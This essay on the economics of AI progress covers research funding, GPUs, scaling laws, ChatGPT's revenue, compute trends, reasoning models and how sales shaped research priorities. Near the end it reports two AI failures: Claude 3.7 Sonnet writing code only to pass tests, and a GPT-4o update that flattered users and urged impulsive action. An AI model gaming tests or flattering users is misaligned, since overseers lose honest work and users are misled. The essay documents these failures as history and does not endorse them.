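American sponsors were becoming more demanding too. In 1969 Congress restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a direct military use. Funding for the leading laboratories hardly fell, according to the National Research Council, but DARPA wanted more reports and tangible results. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. One system, HARPY, came close to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled the details of the test beforehand. Although the technique had arguably worked, some of DARPA's managers considered the programme a failure, and the agency did not fund the planned second stage.

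### Expert systems and Lisp machines

AI first had paying customers in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from a human specialist. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, used one called XCON to work out which parts belonged in each computer it sold. Many developers wrote expert systems on Lisp machines, computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, examined the new companies that served this market, including the Lisp machine maker Symbolics, whose product sales fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988.

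The hardware and the software failed for different reasons. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough for most purposes and cost much less. Buyers still wanted to run their programs but would no longer pay extra for a specialized machine. This is close to what Christensen meant by performance overshoot. Expert systems were, in John McCarthy's word, brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. They also required more training than buyers expected. Some companies saved a lot of money with them, but many others were disappointed.

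Some of the commercial demand was publicly funded. DARPA had paid for many expert-system projects that used Symbolics machines, and part of the company's decline coincided with cuts in that funding. A manufacturer's sales figures could therefore make AI look more independent of the government than it was.

Expert systems continued to sell. The National Research Council cites 1997 estimates of more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use and a North American market worth about $250 million a year. But these sales did little to advance AI in general, partly because developers couldn't use extra revenue to make a system much more capable. Someone had to interview the specialist and write each rule by hand, and the more rules a system had, the harder it was to maintain. Demand can speed up research only if researchers know how to turn money into progress, which they mostly didn't in the 1980s.

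### Chips that other customers paid for

Speech recognition recovered partly because computers became faster. James and Janet Baker developed a statistical method in DARPA's speech programme and then moved to IBM, where their program took about an hour on a large computer to decode one spoken sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and funded it with simpler products and government contracts until ordinary personal computers were fast enough. In 1997 they launched a program that understood continuous speech. Meanwhile, people who used computers for letters and spreadsheets had paid for many generations of faster processors. ALPAC had already observed in 1966 that the computer industry developed its machines with its own money and that language research had contributed little to that development.

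The most important case was neural networks, the family of programs that includes today's frontier models. Universities and public grants supported much of the research on them through the 1990s and 2000s, when few other AI researchers thought the work promising. Neural networks had some commercial uses, such as reading the amounts on bank cheques, but nobody sold enough of them to pay for specialised chips.

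The video game market funded the development of the chips used to train neural networks. A graphics processor, or GPU, draws a scene by doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of similar arithmetic. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2012, Nvidia, a leading maker of GPUs, had revenue of about $4 billion, mostly from graphics, and spent about $1 billion on research and development, more than any AI laboratory could have afforded.

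Later in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now known as AlexNet in an image-recognition competition. They trained the network, which had 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million labelled images for five or six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that had launched at about $500 each. Each program in the competition had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry from another team. They wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", and they could count on faster GPUs because gamers would buy them.

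Gamers paid for the speed of the chips, but AI researchers could use that speed easily only because Nvidia had bet on customers it did not yet have. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for general calculation, and it built support for CUDA into its gaming cards. Few gamers had asked for this. Nvidia hoped to attract scientists and engineers, and that business took years to grow large.

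### Laboratories paid for by advertising

AlexNet's success set off a competition to hire the few people who understood neural networks. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013 for a reported $44 million, and early in 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, for a reported £400 million. Facebook opened its own laboratory in December 2013. Both companies could easily afford research without a product. In 2017 advertising brought in about 86% of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, and about 98% of Facebook's.

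In 2018 DeepMind lost £470 million on revenue of £103 million, all of which came from other parts of Alphabet. A year later Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind's best-known achievement of those years, a program that beat the world's leading players of the board game Go, was not a response to demand from advertisers.

Google did have many uses for AI, though. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres, according to a 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google. The company therefore designed its own AI chip, the TPU. Also in 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. They tested it mainly on translation. Hundreds of millions of people were by then using Google's free translation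 service, although ALPAC had found no pressing need for machine translation half a century earlier.

This is indirect demand pull. Google's users got translation for free, and advertisers paid for their attention. A useful feature was worth developing if it kept people on Google's services, but nobody had to show that a particular research project would pay for itself. Advertising profits also made researchers less dependent on outside investors, so Google was probably more patient than a start-up with the same ideas would have been, and it was very patient with DeepMind.

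### OpenAI and the years of scaling before revenue

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others. It said in its founding announcement that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI later said that donors had given it less than $140 million in total. In 2017 its leaders calculated how much compute an AI as capable as a person might need, and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year, far more than donations had brought in.

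In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it did this because it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and did not mention customers' needs. In an interview that May, Altman said that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no idea how it might earn some. It had told investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to make them a return.

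Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said in its announcement that "the most obvious way to cover costs is to build a product", but that doing so would change its focus, so it intended to license some of its technology instead. Microsoft had a more pressing motive, which was fear of falling behind Google. A month earlier, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had told its chief executive that he was "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training large models, according to an email that a US court later released. That fear reflected expected demand, since Google's lead would matter commercially only if people eventually wanted what the models could do. But neither company had a sales forecast that a year of poor sales could have disproved.

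Investors did soon have a technical forecast. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss $L$, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. If a developer divides its compute $C$ well between the size of the model and the amount of training, they found that approximately

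$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, since $10^{-0.05}$ is 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute ($2^{20}$). These are poor returns by most standards, but they were predictable, and trends of this kind held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Lighthill had described methods that more computing power hardly improved. Now a developer could tell an investor roughly how much a larger budget would improve the next model's predictions.

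"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" came out six months after Microsoft invested in OpenAI, so it can't have caused the investment, although OpenAI's staff already believed in scaling. It more plausibly explains what followed. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. Its loss stayed close to the predicted trend, but it could also do new tasks after seeing a few examples, which no one could have predicted from a forecast of its loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and several of their co-authors then left to found Anthropic, which raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022 before it sold anything. Some of those backers cared more about AI safety than about profit, so this money was not purely a bet on future customers.

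The 2020 paper's forecast was partly wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Their model outperformed one four times its size that was trained with the same amount of compute. An investor who trusted the 2020 paper would have been right that scaling worked, but would have paid to train models inefficiently.

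OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API in June 2020 and left customers to work out its uses. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. In June 2022, Microsoft's GitHub started charging $10 a month for Copilot, a programming assistant based on a descendant of GPT-3. These sales came after the decisions to build the models.

### How much each force explains

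Technology push best explains the models of this period. Researchers usually produced a result before they had anyone to sell it to, and sponsors tolerated the lack of a market longer than a lack of progress. But sponsors nearly always hoped for a practical use, and ALPAC's sponsors might have been more forgiving if translators had been scarce. Technical opportunity also doesn't fully explain when funders withdrew, because budgets, politics and a badly designed test all played a part.

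Demand explains much more of the progress in chips. Without the games market, researchers would probably have discovered the same methods but waited years longer to show that they worked at scale. Because the games market did not depend on AI, a disappointing year in AI research did not reduce sales of graphics cards, and the hardware kept improving through periods when hardly anyone would have paid to improve it for AI.

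This arrangement could last only while AI was cheap. A university could buy two gaming cards, but training compute was already growing several-fold a year, and no other industry was going to produce what frontier developers needed as a by-product. They had to raise the capital themselves, on the expectation that AI itself would be valuable. According to documents that *Fortune* reported, OpenAI expected revenue of less than $30 million in 2022 and expenses of about $545 million, so investors were still covering about 95% of its costs when it launched ChatGPT that November.

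## Whether progress sped up once AI began to sell

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. According to *The Atlantic*, some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million people signed up within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023.

ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had finished training early in 2022. The technology therefore existed for most of a year before ChatGPT's release, and almost nobody was asking for it.

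Google and Microsoft reacted before ChatGPT had earned much. In December 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not offered it to the general public. In January 2023 Microsoft promised OpenAI billions more, reportedly $10 billion, and two weeks later it added an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. In February Google announced its chatbot Bard, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a telescope. In April Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

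OpenAI only began selling a $20 monthly subscription that February, so Google and Microsoft were responding to expected demand. Google feared for its advertising business, and Microsoft hoped to take some of it.

OpenAI's revenue grew from almost nothing in 2022 to more than $20 billion in 2025, on Friar's annualized figures. Annualized figures overstate a growing company's revenue for the year, because they treat its latest sales as if they had lasted all year. Press reports put full-year revenue at about $3.7 billion for 2024 and about $13 billion for 2025, which is still a huge increase from 2022. If paying customers drive frontier development, their effect should be visible after 2022.

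### Training compute kept to its trend

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates how fast training compute grew for models released between 2010 and May 2024. The last row below comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and Epoch AI gives its interval elsewhere.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
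|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
| Ten largest to date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest to date | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Ten largest language models to date | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| Frontier language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5× | 4–6 |

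None of these rates shows a jump in 2022. The clearest change was a slowdown around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computers available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Language models also grew faster before mid-2020, while they were catching up with the largest models of other kinds.

GPT-3, from May 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Growth of four to five times a year from there gives between $1 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{25}$ by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is $2 \times 10^{25}$. The prediction would have been less precise with only the data from before GPT-3, which allowed for growth of anything between three and seven times a year. ChatGPT's customers can't have influenced GPT-4's size, because OpenAI finished training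 GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT.

The largest training run in Epoch's data is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The training compute of the largest runs grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's compute, and the estimates are uncertain enough that either rate could be anywhere between about three and six. But there is no sign that the largest runs grew faster once AI began to sell.

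Strictly, the test is whether spending sped up once AI began to sell. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch's more recent figure is 3.5 times a year since 2020. Spending may therefore have accelerated, but the two estimates use different methods, and the faster period begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

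Frontier training was growing about as fast when there were hardly any customers, which counts against the claim that customers caused the growth. But they may still have helped sustain it. At 3.5 times a year, the cost of a run rises 43-fold in three years. Microsoft could pay for the runs of 2022 out of curiosity and fear of Google, but it is hard to imagine anyone paying 43 times as much for a product that had found no users. Without ChatGPT, growth might well have slowed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes OpenAI and Anthropic's ability to expand their compute faster than the world total to revenue and funding together. A straight trend line can't show whether sales were needed to keep growth at its old rate.

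A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so money that investors committed in 2023 could have had little effect on the largest runs before 2025. Data that end in May 2024 are too early to show that effect, and the interval for the latest of those years, 1.5 to 11.8, is wide enough to hide even a doubling of the growth rate. Grok 4 and the figures to 2026 are better evidence.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter did jump after ChatGPT. It grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and by about 2.5 times a year from 2024. Companies used those chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train the largest models. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, so customers' money could have improved the models without making the largest training run any bigger. Checking whether it did requires looking at what the models could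 do.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test models. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$. A third number, $\alpha_b$, describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is

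$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model is rated as highly capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark is rated as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on the benchmarks used for each.

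On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 88% and one at 160 would score 98%. The first two ten-point steps in ECI each add 38 percentage points to the benchmark score, but the last adds only 10. The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

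Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied the index to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record, and in the best fit the lines met in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch rounds to 90%. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, but two lines beat a single line in 80% to 90% of resamples of the data.

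Progress has continued at about the faster rate. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024, using data to 1 September 2026. Epoch's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, stood at 165.3 on 3 September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*.

The compute used in the largest training runs didn't start growing any faster, so it doesn't explain the bend. Under a scaling law, multiplying compute by the same factor every year should give roughly steady progress on a scale like this. The remaining explanation is the way developers were using their compute.

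### Competition or a new method?

The market could plausibly have sped up progress. By the spring of 2024, OpenAI's revenue had been rising for more than a year, but it had lost its lead. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released that February, scored 126.5 on the ECI, against 126.2 for GPT-4. Epoch AI has argued that companies have to keep improving their models because rivals, and even open-weight models, soon catch up.

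Some evidence also suggests that competition increased at about the right time. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) dates a break in token prices to May 2024. That month OpenAI offered GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, down from $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026. But Du's test uses only 60 prices, 16 of them from before the break, and the paper bases its inference that competition caused the break on other events that month. A price war could also have slowed progress at the frontier by turning engineers' attention to making existing models cheaper.

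The technical explanation is that OpenAI found a new way to train models. In September 2024 it released the first versions of o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checking process identifies the successful attempts, and training adjusts the model to reason more often in the ways that worked. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, so developers had a second way to use compute to make models more capable.

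The estimated break in April 2024 falls five months before o1, and even its 90% interval ends in August, probably because of the method used. Epoch's two lines have to meet, whereas its later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope. In September 2024 the trend for reasoning models was already nearly five points above the trend for other models. A line that can't jump must start climbing early to reach that height, and at eight extra points a year it needs about seven months. A jump in September would therefore produce a fitted bend at roughly the same time as Epoch's, in the spring. A separate estimate, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, puts the break in October 2024.

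The two explanations differ on which models should have improved faster. If revenue and competition caused the speedup, all of a rich developer's models should have improved faster, whatever the training method, and developers without much revenue should have fallen behind. If reinforcement learning caused it, reasoning models should have improved faster than other models from the same company, and a poorer company that copied the method should have made similar gains.

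The record so far fits the second set of predictions better. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best models without this training improved by about 6 points a year, even though OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in 2024. Progress was no faster than in the year before AI sold in quantity, when the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 7 points, though scores from that time are very uncertain. DeepSeek was owned by a hedge fund and had little revenue. Its V3 model scored 133 in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released less than a month later, scored nearly 140.

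This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of reinforcement learning. Once developers saw that the method worked, they presumably assigned their best people to it and neglected the alternatives, which would have held back the models trained without it.

Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without other tools. It showed no acceleration, although there were few early results to compare. Programming earns a lot of money, so faster progress there could reflect either market demand or technical progress. Competition mathematics has few buyers but suits reinforcement learning well, so faster progress there fits the technical explanation better.

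Some of the acceleration may not be real. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ because the size of its intervals depends on the statistical model and equal steps need not be equal improvements. Benchmark designers also respond to the models they test, so several measures could show the same false acceleration. These are good reasons not to treat 90% as a precise figure. They matter less for the comparison between o1 and GPT-4.5, which were tested on many of the same benchmarks within a few months of each other.

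Public evidence suggests that experimental results, rather than sales, led OpenAI to assign more chips to reasoning, though the best evidence would be the company's own records of when and why it did so. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI were already training models to check solutions to school mathematics problems in 2021. Hunter Lightman, one of the researchers behind o1, recalled in a 2025 *TechCrunch* article that he was working on mathematics when his colleagues launched ChatGPT, and that the company backed the project after the team showed it evidence. Researchers' memories of their own success deserve some caution, and by the time OpenAI backed the project, it also had customers' money to fund it.

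Reinforcement learning better explains when progress sped up and for which models. Revenue probably mattered more to how long the faster rate lasted. OpenAI said o3, which followed within months, used about ten times as much training compute as o1. Reasoning models also generate far more tokens per answer, so they would have been expensive and little used if nobody had been willing to pay for the answers.

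### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. The model used about ten times as much initial training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and said at the launch that it might not keep the model in its API. In April it announced that developers would lose access in July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which cost $2 and $8, and said the newer model performed as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost.

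The index supports OpenAI's account. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-4.1 scores 137.5. Few developers would pay 37 times as much per input token for a tenth of a point, which is enough to explain why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. OpenAI was also short of chips (Sam Altman said it had run out of GPUs), and each GPT-4.5 answer used computing power that could have produced many answers from a less demanding model.

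GPT-4.5 was not a technical failure, though. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much benchmark scores should improve with more initial training compute, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the estimate. But by 2025, scaling up initial training was no longer the best way to spend the money. OpenAI's own o1, released before GPT-4.5, scored 142.7.

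GPT-4.5's general ability also didn't help it much in coding, the most lucrative market. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model from the previous October. He calls this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. The Claude model scores 134.3 on the ECI, three points below GPT-4.5.

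GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Earlier GPT models had each used far more training compute than the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch estimates that it used about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with a range from $2 \times 10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$. GPT-4.5 used $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the figures Du uses. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with perhaps a sixth of the compute.

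The cost of serving customers doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI apparently spent less on training GPT-5 than it had before. A small model is cheaper to serve, and the savings can be large. At the sales volume that Heron, the made-up model from earlier, needed to break even, every dollar added to the cost of serving a million tokens adds $1 billion to the total. But serving costs depend on the size of the model, and a developer can spend a large training budget on a small model by training it for longer. If OpenAI had cared only about serving costs, it could have made GPT-5 small and still spent as much on training as before. It apparently didn't, which suggests that it expected little from the extra training.

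Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the technical explanation: OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, on a smaller model. The two explanations are hard to separate completely. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a huge number of attempts, so a large model is expensive to train this way for the same reason it is expensive to serve. Still, OpenAI would probably have made the same decision even if its customers had willingly paid GPT-4.5's prices, because post-training offered better returns. Epoch expected the fall in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more.

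### DeepSeek and the Jevons argument

In January 2025, investors took seriously the possibility that developers would need fewer chips if they could get more capability from less compute. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million, and on 20 January it released R1 with open weights. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1. A week later, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's US download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. The fall erased almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at that point.

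The $5.6 million figure was less surprising than it seemed, because it left out salaries, experiments and earlier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months old, at a cost not far below the trend. DeepSeek had published its figure a month before shares fell. Investors were reacting to the publicity, which shows that their beliefs can follow technical news only loosely. That August, investors ignored the apparently bad news that GPT-5 had disappointed many commentators, and use of OpenAI's models rose, according to *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*.

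Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the fall in chip shares with a post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again!" In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper power made engines worth using in more places, and the additional engines burned more coal than the better designs saved. Nadella expected more efficient AI to increase the use of chips in the same way.

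The argument depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose that a new method divides the compute needed for each task by $k$, and that sellers cut their prices by the same factor. If the elasticity of demand is $\varepsilon$, use grows by a factor of $k^{\varepsilon}$. Total compute is use multiplied by compute per task, so it changes by

$$\frac{k^{\varepsilon}}{k} = k^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

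When tasks need less compute, total compute use rises only if the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1. For example, if tasks need a tenth of the compute they used to and the elasticity is 1.5, people use AI about 32 times as much and total compute roughly triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI use roughly triples and total compute falls by about two-thirds.

Sellers also have to pass the savings on. If a developer with little competition keeps its price and takes a larger profit, buyers have no reason to use more. R1's price made it harder for OpenAI to do this. Du takes R1's price as proof that o1's price reflected market power, but it doesn't prove this, since R1 was a different model and DeepSeek may have accepted a very low profit.

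Tokens must also be a large part of the cost of using AI. If they account for a fifth of the cost of a job, and the rest goes on staff and software, a tenfold fall in token prices makes the whole job only 18% cheaper. The response to lower prices can also fade, because once AI has taken over the tasks that people want done, a further price cut won't create many more.

Compute kept growing. Nvidia's shares were at a record high by the end of June 2025. According to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's list, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times, so efficiency and the supply of chips increased together. But this doesn't establish that the elasticity is above 1. Models were also improving, which gave people more reason to use them at any given price. Mowery and Rosenberg's warning about earlier technologies, that growing sales alone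 don't show why people bought, applies here too.

The Jevons argument also concerns total compute, and frontier models account for only part of that. More use helps chip makers whichever model people choose, but frontier developers need a gross profit on the tokens they sell. If competition drives the price down to the cost of serving, they can't recover the cost of training at any volume. Because R1's weights are open, a cloud company can sell access to it without paying DeepSeek.

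Amodei gave a separate reason to expect frontier spending to hold up. When training becomes more efficient, he wrote, developers put the savings into a more capable model, because greater capability is so valuable. This is a Jevons argument about training, and it holds only if someone is willing to pay for the additional capability, or at least to finance it in the hope that others will pay.

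## How selling AI changed what developers research

Before ChatGPT, language-model developers had little revenue to guide their decisions about which abilities to improve. Since 2023, they have been able to see which uses customers pay for, which answers users like and which discoveries rivals copy, and this has affected both what they research and what they publish.

### Code and agents

In Acemoglu and Linn's equation for drugs, the amount of research on a drug category depends on the profit it offers multiplied by how productive the research is. Among AI skills, programming probably has the highest combined value.

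Programmers are expensive, and their employers are used to buying software for them. Code generation was a key reason Anthropic's run rate, or annualized revenue, reached $3 billion at the end of May 2025, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. That month Anthropic made Claude Code widely available. It is an agent, a system in which a model works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and correcting its own mistakes. By July Claude Code had a run rate of more than $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). Cursor, a competing tool that also used Anthropic's models, had increased its run rate tenfold in seven months, to $500 million. In December Anthropic announced that Claude Code's run rate had passed $1 billion.

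Code also suits reinforcement learning, the method behind o1, because a computer can check it. Programmers routinely write tests, which are small programs that run a piece of software and report whether it behaves correctly. In a simple version of the training, the model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, here 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to

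$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A developer therefore needs a huge supply of problems that its model can solve some of the time, and a check cheap enough to run millions of times. Public software projects supply both, because they contain years of past bug fixes, many of them with tests. A legal brief has no such test. A lawyer might need an hour to judge it, and a second lawyer might disagree.

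Code can pass its tests and still be bad software. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code just to pass the tests, without solving the underlying problem. Tests are also a poor measure of whether another programmer could understand the code a year later.

It is hard to know how much developers worked on code because it brought in revenue and how much because tests could check it automatically. Models improved quickly at competition mathematics, which had few buyers, so an automatic check can evidently attract research by itself. Revenue better explains why developers went beyond contest problems to long, messy tasks in real software, and why Anthropic bought Bun, a company that makes tools for running JavaScript programs. Developers also want coding models for their own research, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, describes using AI to build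 better AI as Anthropic's core business plan.

### Cheaper serving

A laboratory without customers has little reason to care how much a finished model costs to run. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and processing $T$ tokens for customers takes about $2NT$. The total is

$$C \approx 6ND + 2NT,$$

so serving takes more compute than the training run once customers have used three times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

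Suppose Heron, the made-up model from earlier, has 100 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens. The training run takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Serving the quadrillion tokens that the developer needs to sell to break even takes $2 \times 10^{26}$, about 33 times as many. Suppose also that a model half the size could match Heron if it trained on four times as many tokens. Training would take twice as many operations, but serving would take half as many, and the total would fall by almost half. Without customers, there would be no savings from serving, and the smaller model would take twice as much computation to get the same result.

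Developers can also improve a small model by distillation, which trains it on the output of a larger one. This output is more informative than correct answers alone, because it can include the steps of a solution or the probability of each possible next word. DeepSeek tested this in January 2025 on a model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions from R1, the company's much larger reasoning model.

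A good cheap model may depend on an expensive one, so work on efficiency competes with frontier research less than it appears to. Efficiency also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, so developers would have wanted it even if they had sold nothing. Sales made efficiency far more valuable, because the saving applies to every token a customer uses.

Distillation works on other companies' models too. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. If so, Anthropic earns money from its competitors' research but risks losing its lead to them.

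### Training on users' approval

ChatGPT users can rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives OpenAI plentiful free data on what its customers like. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model trained partly on these ratings and had to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, scoring its answers on several measures, including correctness, safety and user approval. The result depends on how much weight each measure gets. OpenAI did not disclose its weights, but invented numbers can show their effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness makes up 90% of the reward and approval 10%, the candid answer scores higher,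 0.77 to 0.63. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The updated model supported users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

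Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery, and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over problems with model behaviour, even when user tests look good.

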